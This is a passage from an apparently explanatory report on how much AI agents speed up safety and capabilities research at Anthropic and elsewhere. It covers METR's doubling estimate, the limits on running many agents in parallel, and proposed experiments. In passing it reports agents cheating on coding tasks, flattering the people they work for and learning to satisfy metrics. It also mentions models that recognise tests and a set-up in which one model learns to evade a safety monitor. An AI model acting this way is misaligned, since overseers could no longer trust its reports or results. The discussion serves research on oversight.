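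Anthropic calls the recipe roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, apparently based on the number of training examples. That comparison leaves out the other solutions Sonnet 5 tried and the audits needed to score them.

### Evidence from other groups

Anthropic designed, ran and scored both experiments. It has published the code, so other groups can repeat them, but the closest results from outside Anthropic so far come from different tasks.

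In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Tan, He and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested ten agents on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, an agent had to find the best-matching feature among 131,072 by writing sample sentences and seeing which features responded. The best agent scored 65.8 on an average of three measures, against 85.6 for features that experts had picked.

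The agents did almost as well as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but much worse at finding features that change what the model writes when amplified (31.5 against 57.8). Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their own measurements. Each agent completed the whole set three times. The top two agents were 0.4 points apart, but the winner's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 across runs, so the results don't show which was better.

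People did better than the agents here but worse than them in Anthropic's experiments. One likely reason is that Anthropic's agents got a score after every attempt, while these agents had to decide for themselves when they had found the right feature and got no feedback from the evaluation until they had submitted it. Agents have done even worse on open questions, where no program can score the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors rejected both results.

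Expert answers are also an imperfect standard for judging agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's apparent agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems in the evaluation, and that the agents' output can vary a lot between runs.

Google DeepMind has automated some safety work on its own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search for better probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model keeps rewriting the best programs found so far, to look for probe designs that would carry over to new situations. They also used it to find more effective attacks for testing their models. So at least one other leading lab has found safety problems that suit this kind of search.

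Safety does not reliably improve when agents are not told to improve it. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained chat assistants on human feedback, with no safety requirement in their instructions. Some safety results improved and others got worse. The agents also tended to use narrow tests to choose between versions of their assistants. A lab therefore needs to measure safety separately before counting general work on a better assistant toward its safety yield.

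### What a yield figure should report

People still largely choose the scores that agents try to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents create new benchmarks and found that humans are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with the ideas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that people must judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and whether a model has improved or has only learned to satisfy the metric.

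A lab that wants credit for what its safety agents achieved should publish at least the following:

- The score on a test that the agents could neither see nor query, next to the untrained model's score on the same test. A percentage of the gap closed can make a small change look large when the gap was small to begin with.
- How many methods the agents tried, and how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the whole run.
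- What people achieved, in how many hours, and whether they could revise their work. The best human result belongs beside the agents' best, and the average beside the average.
- Every transfer test, including the failures, with the size of the model and the name of the method.
- Changes in general abilities and in refusals of harmless requests, with margins of error narrow enough to reveal a loss that customers would notice.
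- How much cheating the researchers found and how they looked for it.
- Total agent-hours and experiment compute, including the runs that came to nothing.

Budget holders also need to see how the score rose during a run, because they are usually deciding whether to pay for more hours. Across the ten main runs of the August project, the score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the attempts, so an average attempt in that quarter contributed about twelve times as much as an average later one. The average yield over the whole run would therefore greatly overstate what another day of the same search would bring.

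## Measuring what agents add to capabilities research

Anthropic's two safety projects measured how far agents got on particular problems. For capabilities research, evaluators have tried to measure how much faster a company's models have improved since agents came into use, which is a broader measure. Budget holders need that figure because safety research has to keep up with that pace. The best estimate for Anthropic is that the pace of improvement has about doubled. AI help is probably the main cause, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the doubling.

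### Reading a speedup off a capability index

A single benchmark, or standard test, is little use for tracking models over several years, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining more than fifty benchmarks. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI uses the results of models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is, then gives every model a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

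To estimate a speedup, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits one straight line to the models from before agents came into use and another to the models since. The speedup is the later slope divided by the earlier one. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, a speedup of about 1.9 times.

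The analyst then has to remove the effect of anything else that could have steepened the trend, most obviously computing power. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but steady growth helped in both periods, so it can't explain why the second was faster. Compute could explain the difference only if its growth rate had changed, and the same is true of hiring.

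The effect of tuning to benchmarks is harder to remove. A lab that trains its models on problems like those in the tests will raise their scores more than their usefulness. The line will get steeper if the lab does this more than it used to.

Faster progress in capabilities is not by itself evidence that agents contributed, because a new training technique can also cause it. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration by comparing how well different curves predicted data that wasn't used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

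### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the project, which ran from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

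METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The index alone gives 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the analyst's choices. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9.

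Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With released models only, a reader could still argue that there was a single jump, at the Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from Anthropic's records of the unreleased models and did not ask to try them. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the data that most strengthen the case for a lasting change.

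The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its later, faster progress was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Alternatively, the rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Their scores would then make progress before October 2025 look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low. The 1.9 estimate is more relevant to Anthropic's own research budget, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole industry.

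All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and progress elsewhere looks slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes newer METR tests that include tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to research next is closer to these tasks than to a coding benchmark, so the doubling may not extend to all of capabilities research.

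### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The 80 percent figure is for October 2026, a year after the line steepened. METR thinks that causes other than AI likely played a large part at the start, and the timing supports this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rated how much of each kind of model-building work Claude did. Globaia reports that Claude led 1 percent of this work in March 2026, five months after the line steepened, and 26 percent in August. Claude was already assisting with most of the work in 2025, but such assistance seems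 a weak explanation for a sudden doubling.

Something other than agents may have started the faster pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, so perhaps the same training technique reached Anthropic later. This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as the one about agents. It is a weaker answer to METR's claim that AI now sustains the pace, but the evidence for that claim is mostly secret.

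Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up Anthropic's researchers and disputes the 80 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli's argument is about all the compute that research uses, including the experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them on. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

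software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the rate of progress by adding labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If research compute also doubles, labor only has to double, and nearly half of the speedup comes from the added compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50 percent.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because agents made them worth buying, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. Separating the agents' direct help from the extra compute is still useful for someone dividing a budget, because any company with the agents gets their direct help, but Anthropic chose to use the extra chips for experiments and could have used them for something else.

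The table shows the speedup from AI alone under each view. The calculation assumes that the causes multiply, so if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, the speedup from AI alone is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

| Overall speedup | From AI, if its share is 50% | From AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

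Not long ago, some specialists would have thought any figure in the table from 1.4 up was high. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What a reader can't check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, as long as METR was free to disclose that it had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a fair concern for both safety and commercial reasons.

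The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can partly check the change of pace, since nostalgebraist finds it in public scores without any internal models. The 80 percent is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the speedup to AI, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Bot Mutiny also relays METR's disclosures that a team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, and that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

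The redacted bottlenecks matter for planning next year's budget. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months in algorithms, compute or data, although its view changed several times during the project. Globaia compares two forecasts that fit the same scores. If the speedup was a single jump and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years' worth. A lab that expects the faster forecast would want much more safety research finished by the end of 2027. The public evidence doesn't show which forecast to expect.

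### Anthropic's estimate and METR's review of it

Anthropic gave a lower figure three months before METR's assessment. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic also lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning better models no longer scored much higher on them.

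The unpublished version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there at just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

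The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it gets attention because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

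METR had found a more basic weakness in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) judged that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence. A company's own estimate of its speedup deserves more weight when the company publishes the measurements behind it, and neither risk report gave readers much detail about those measurements.

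### More code, faster tasks, faster progress

Depending on what they measure, estimates of how much agents help range from less than 2 times to more than 50.

The amount of code agents write is the easiest contribution to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have got round to before. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years. It would not have made sense to spend four years of an engineer's time on those fixes, so the saving is worth less than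 four years' pay.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as older code. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. This makes the assumption about quality plausible for recent code, but it doesn't show whether the code is as concise. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

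Measured gains on single tasks can be much larger. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But these figures measure how much faster the finished program runs, and agents that excel at this task remove only one of the delays in a lab's research.

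METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring how fast people work. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 runs needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 runs achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two agents, the speedup leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added.

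Experiments that compare work with and without AI have become harder to run. METR's early-2025 study found that developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) tried to update that result, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. METR believes that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

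Surveys fill some of the gap, though they rely on self-reports. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed speed and value separately, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

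Overall progress is slower to respond than any of these, because labor is only one of the things it depends on. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to show how large the effect on researchers would have to be:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If training compute kept to its old trend, the algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast once the uncertainty is allowed for.
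2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes up with the square root of labor, so labor must have sped up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for months takes still more labor, maybe 10 times as much in all.

Cotra describes the final figure as very uncertain. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would make the second step about 3.5 to 7.4 times, and Tadepalli's point about extra research compute would lower it further. Still, the direction of the argument is sound, and it explains why staff who say they work four times as fast may be right even though the models are improving only twice as fast.

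That also makes claims about staff productivity hard to believe. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took the fourfold claim to mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely at the time. A budget holder who hears that agents have made researchers "four times more productive" should ask which of these the speaker means.

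### A sharper jump at OpenAI

OpenAI has published data that show an even more sudden change, on a different scale. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had held back from training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

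The factor of seven is not comparable with METR's factor of two, because the earlier decline was so slow that even a modest absolute change produces a large ratio. The figures also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the industry's progress from 2024 on came from the reasoning training that follows pretraining.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary events could explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated ideas and then used chips it already had for several bigger runs. gw does not claim to be certain, but the timing favors this explanation.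 OpenAI's agents mainly wrote code in January 2026, so they probably did not cause a change that began the next month, though they may well have contributed to the later models.

None of these figures has a direct counterpart for safety research. Producing one would require a safety score with several years of history from before agents, and a way to separate the agents' help from the effects of extra money and staff. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped with that separation, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. If METR's central guesses are right, agents would have to speed up safety research at Anthropic by a factor of more than about 1.7 to accelerate it more than capabilities research.

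## Testing whether more agents at once speed up safety research

The most obvious way to get a speedup of that size is to run more agents. Copying an agent takes no hiring or training, and Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Neither of Anthropic's two safety projects tested this. Experiments on other kinds of research suggest that the first few extra agents usually help and later ones add much less.

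### How serial work limits a team

Amdahl's law, named after a computer engineer who studied machines with several processors in the 1960s, puts an upper limit on what a team can gain. It splits a job into parts that agents can do at the same time and serial work, meaning steps that must wait for earlier steps. If s is the fraction of the job that is serial and n is the number of agents, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

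Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, 20 of them serial. A hundred agents can share the other 80 hours of work and finish it in 48 minutes, but the serial steps still take 20 hours. The project therefore takes 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times as fast as with one agent. If only 5 of the 100 hours are serial, it takes just under 6 hours, about 17 times as fast.

| Serial share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
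|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

For a large team, cutting the serial work helps far more than adding agents. With 100 agents and a serial share of 20 percent, adding 900 more agents raises the speedup from 4.8 to 5.0, while halving the serial share instead raises it to 9.2.

Training runs are one reason some of the work has to be done in sequence. If 800 agents had shared the April project's 800 hours, each would have had one hour, and the longest training runs, which took almost two hours, would not have finished. Even if each agent had just enough time to finish one run, it could not have used the result to plan another.

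The law is optimistic in assuming that agents never duplicate work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second copy of a factory makes more goods, while a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing. So extra agents help only if they do different work and the team can combine the results. Trammell expects agents to coordinate better than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code instantly, but thinks this would be a large one-time gain that doesn't remove the limit.

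In another respect, the law understates the benefit of a bigger team, which may find a better answer and not just the same answer sooner. How much better the answer is depends on how widely ideas vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 ideas is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, against 2.5 for the best of 100, a small gain for ten times the work. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, ten times as many attempts might turn up something three times as good. Tuning a fix for a well-studied failure is probably closer to the first case, while searching for a new approach to alignment could be closer to the second.

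### What Anthropic's teams of agents showed

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent on one team a different, loosely described research direction, and let the agents on the other team choose for themselves. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The agents that chose for themselves soon settled on a few kinds of method, such as training a model on its own outputs.

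The August results point the other way. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human researchers' written ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, they gave teams of five agents either no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, and ran each kind of team seven times. The teams with no human idea scored highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

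Teams with five different ideas produced more varied work early on than teams that shared one idea. Their early methods were equivalent to an even spread across 3.7 of the eight possible families of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared an idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs, all the teams had narrowed to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

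These findings may be compatible. The April directions were vague and kept the agents apart for the whole run. The August ideas were detailed proposals that the agents could abandon, and every August team began with a survey of the literature, which may already have given the team enough variety. The April result also rests on one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. Assigning directions takes so little effort that a lab may as well do it when a problem is new. But if five agents end up trying variations of one method, adding ninety-five more would probably produce more variations of that method.

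Rejecting predictable ideas is another way to keep agents from pursuing the same ones. Chen and colleagues tried this on two failures, using a model to judge how surprising each proposal was. These runs scored as well as or better than ordinary runs. In the independent Petri audit, however, the winning method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so novelty alone is a poor guide to which agents should get more time.

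A team of five agents is supposed to benefit from sharing results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents posted their findings, the share of the sycophancy gap that the team closed after 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Removing the literature review, with internet access off in both cases, lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these gaps. A team with the review but no internet also beat the team that had both by six points, about as much as the forum seemed to add, which suggests that the figures are noisy.

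How agents share findings may also matter. In Wen and colleagues' early trials, copying all findings into each agent's workspace worked better than making agents search a database, because the agents came across useful results they would not have thought to look for.

Neither project plotted results against the number of agents, even in its appendices. The teams had five, eight, nine or twelve agents, but they worked on different problems with different models and chips, so comparing them would not show the effect of team size. The twelve-agent runs do show that a large team can stop making progress. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method arrived 80 hours before the week-long run ended, and the next 112 submissions produced nothing better. Those 80 hours took 960 agent-hours and occupied 96 H100s, which would rent for about $31,000 at $3.99 per GPU-hour. On the 32-billion-parameter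 model, however, the score rose from 18.25 on the third day to 21.61 on the last, so stopping both runs after three days would have lost that improvement.

### Larger teams on other tasks

The largest comparison so far covers teams of up to a hundred agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites it from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. On 24-hour tasks, scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* also cites an experiment of 260 configurations, in which coordination helped less as the individual agent got stronger. If that pattern holds, better agents will weaken the case for large teams.

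A group of around ten thousand agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, and people moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups, so the result doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed. Safety research is also harder to check, because a computer can check a proof but not most claims about whether a model is safe.

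Smaller experiments give mixed results. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks, including by 21 percent on a programming-contest problem. They brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model. That task is the most like capabilities research, so capabilities work may not always divide well among agents.

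*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to the results of one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours, so that a lab could predict whether more agents or more time would help. In the formula, an extra agent adds less the longer the team has been running. This is plausible, but the researchers chose a formula with that property before fitting it, so the fit is weak evidence for diminishing returns.

How agents are organized can matter as much as how many there are. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up the small programs that run on AI chips. Teams that shared findings and gave each agent a specialized role produced programs that ran in 2 to 28 percent less time than those of agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, they also beat teams that shared findings but had no specialized roles. *AutoScientists* (2026) advises using only enough agents to keep the available experiment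 compute busy.

### Why safety research may divide less well

The hardest parts of alignment may need new concepts, each of which may depend on the one before. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity from his first idea, and a thousand physicists starting in 1907 would probably not have finished it a thousand times faster. Some alignment researchers expect the theory of how to give an AI reliable goals to develop in the same way.

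If they are right, a lab can end up worse off by speeding everything up. Suppose the serial part of alignment takes three years however many agents work on it, and dangerous models are four years away. If agents halve the time to dangerous models without shortening the serial part, the serial part will finish a year too late, no matter how much other safety work the agents complete.

Checking the research is a second obstacle. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith separates work by how people evaluate it. Some research can be judged by whether it improves a number, and some resembles ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and test predictions. Conceptual research can't be settled by either method, so people have to think and argue about it, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith expects automated research to be hardest to trust when it is conceptual.

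Findings that only people can evaluate pile up when agents produce them faster than people can check them. Suppose each agent produces one finding a day that takes an expert two hours to check, and a lab has four experts with six hours a day to spare. They can check twelve findings a day. A thirteenth agent would add to the backlog without increasing the number of findings checked, unless the experts checked less carefully. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of this pressure to check less carefully. It adds that training agents to win human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

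More agents also don't provide proportionally more evidence when they share blind spots. If ten papers by copies of one model rely on the same false assumption about how models behave, all ten can be wrong. The effect has the same mathematical form as Amdahl's law. If the errors in each pair of n estimates have a correlation of r, the average of the estimates is as reliable as the average of 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/n) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred estimates are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. Having agents check one another's work is therefore a limited remedy for the queue if they all run on the same model.

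Some failures also take a long time to appear. The August agents could test a new method every hour and a half because each failure showed up in short conversations. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. If each test takes three days, a month allows only ten rounds of learning from results, even if a bigger team runs more tests in each round.

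### Replies to the pessimistic case

Much safety research doesn't have these problems. The ten failures in the August project all had scores, and Carlsmith regards much of the rest as ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Automating the experimental research could also help with conceptual work, because agents could run many experiments on ways of checking arguments. The serial part would still take time, but people might need less time to evaluate each step.

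Capabilities researchers also have trouble checking agents' work. Agents cheat on coding tasks and flatter the people they work for, which can mislead a capabilities team as easily as a safety team. Waiting for test results also becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Once models can do week-long tasks, measuring whether a new model is better at them takes a week, unless researchers find a quicker test that predicts the result. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and safety researchers could use the solutions.

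Carlsmith acknowledges that this reply has limits. A company usually discovers a mistaken judgment about capabilities when its model turns out to be disappointing, but a mistaken judgment about safety might lead it to release a dangerous model. Better methods of checking could also arrive too late, after capabilities research has sped up.

Labs can also reduce the amount of serial work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, argues for building the tools before agents are good enough to use them fully. A lab could prepare its tests, monitoring systems and written research proposals now, then plug in each new model on the day it arrives. By Amdahl's law, if this preparation cut the serial share from 20 to 5 percent, the speedup from a hundred agents would rise from 4.8 to 17 times.

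Some preparatory steps also have to come before others. Hobbhahn notes that a lab should be able to detect whether a model recognizes a test before it trusts the model's behavior on that test. The lab also has to establish that a model is a reliable monitor before using it to supervise another. Starting early lets the lab complete these steps before the period when time is shortest.

Faster agents would help with serial work in a way that more agents can't. If a single agent reasons ten times as fast as a person, it might need only one month for a chain of ideas that would take a person ten. Trammell expects individual agents to become better at choosing what to study, which would reduce the number of steps in the chain. A lab whose main obstacle is theory should therefore prefer a stronger or faster agent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

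### Which safety work to give a large team

Fixing known failures is the easiest safety work to divide among agents, because each agent can try its own method on its own chip and a program can score the results. The quality of the tests limits how much this helps. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each team toward a single test. As with the prompt-injection team, their winning methods made almost no difference on average to other tests. Adding agents to a narrow test mostly improves the score on that test. A lab with a hundred agents would probably do better to assign ten agents to each of ten failures than to put them all on one.

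For building tests, Hobbhahn imagines agents maintaining a million complex scenarios while thousands of others attack a model to find its weaknesses. People would still decide which dangers to test for, at least at first. They would also have to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, because a flaw in a test affects every project that uses it. Many agents can easily write scenarios at once, but the scenarios would still have to wait for people to approve them.

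Interpretability research alternates between serial and parallel work. Deciding what counts as a good explanation is a conceptual problem, and one good answer can change everyone's plans. Once researchers have settled on a method, applying it is repetitive, so thousands of agents could label the features inside a model and look for counterexamples to each label. Before then, a large team may be mostly idle.

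Theory is the hardest kind of safety research to divide among many agents. A hundred agents can try different approaches to the same open question, and one of them may succeed, but nobody can build on the answer until someone has recognized that it is right. Theoretical work that ends in a formal proof is an exception, because a computer can check the proof, but people still have to judge whether the theorem describes a real model.

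These are differences of degree, and many projects combine several kinds of work. In monitoring, for example, Hobbhahn expects early gains from varying a monitor's instructions, its training data or the number of monitors that vote, which agents can easily do in parallel. It is harder to set up a contest in which one model learns to evade the monitor while the monitor learns to catch it, and this may need more experienced people.

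### How to run the test

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. That would separate the limits of teamwork from the tendency of any problem to get harder as the easy ideas run out. A lab could do this for safety by combining two comparisons:

| Agents | Hours each, with 480 agent-hours in total | Total agent-hours, with 48 hours for every team |
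|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 48 |
| 10 | 48 | 480 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 4,800 |

Holding total agent-hours constant shows whether working faster makes the results worse. If a hundred agents working for 4.8 hours match one agent working for twenty days, the lab gets the same result sooner with no extra agent time. If they do worse, the difference is the loss from working faster. Holding elapsed time constant shows how much more a lab can achieve before a close release date by paying for more agents. Each agent needs the same amount of experiment compute in every team, or the test will measure a shortage of chips instead of the effect of adding agents.

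The most useful result would be the time each team takes to reach a given score, because Amdahl's law can then be turned around to estimate the serial share:

s = (1/speedup − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

If one agent needs 100 hours and ten agents need 28, the speedup is about 3.6 and the serial share is 20 percent. A hundred agents should then need 20.8 hours. If they take 25, the estimated serial share rises to 24 percent, which suggests that the agents are duplicating work or getting in one another's way. Better coordination might fix that, but it can't remove a real dependence between steps.

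Hidden scoring matters more as teams grow, because a larger team has more chances to get a high score by luck. With a random error of 3 points, as in the earlier example, luck would add about 8 points to the best score among 150 equally good methods and about 10 among 1,500. Comparing teams by their best visible scores would therefore show a benefit of about two points from extra agents even if there were none. The researchers should instead score each team's chosen method once on a hidden test.

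The same teams should also work on a capabilities task that resembles the safety task as closely as possible. For example, they could try to make a small model more honest in one set of runs and better at school mathematics in another, with the same training time, similar room to improve and equally precise tests. Otherwise, the two curves might differ only because one task was easier or had a noisier score.

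Running every team five times on both tasks would take about 63,000 agent-hours. This would cost about $440,000 at the deception project's estimated $7 per agent-hour for inference, training and scoring. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every ten minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a way to study how many agents a human reviewer can keep up with, which scored tasks can't measure. People who aren't experts in the subject would work with agents on research problems that were solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answers. They would try different team structures and methods of review. A lab could vary the number of agents per reviewer and count how often the group reached the right conclusion. The point at which accuracy began to fall would show how many agents a reviewer can supervise, at least on problems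 of that difficulty.

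## Working out which kind of research gains more when agents get cheaper

Besides running more agents, a lab can get more research for its money when each agent-hour gets cheaper. A lower price helps most where agents make up most of the cost. This favors some safety projects but not others, including some of Anthropic's own. People often assume it favors safety research in general, because capabilities research spends so much on chips.

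### How the price of agents changes the cost of a study

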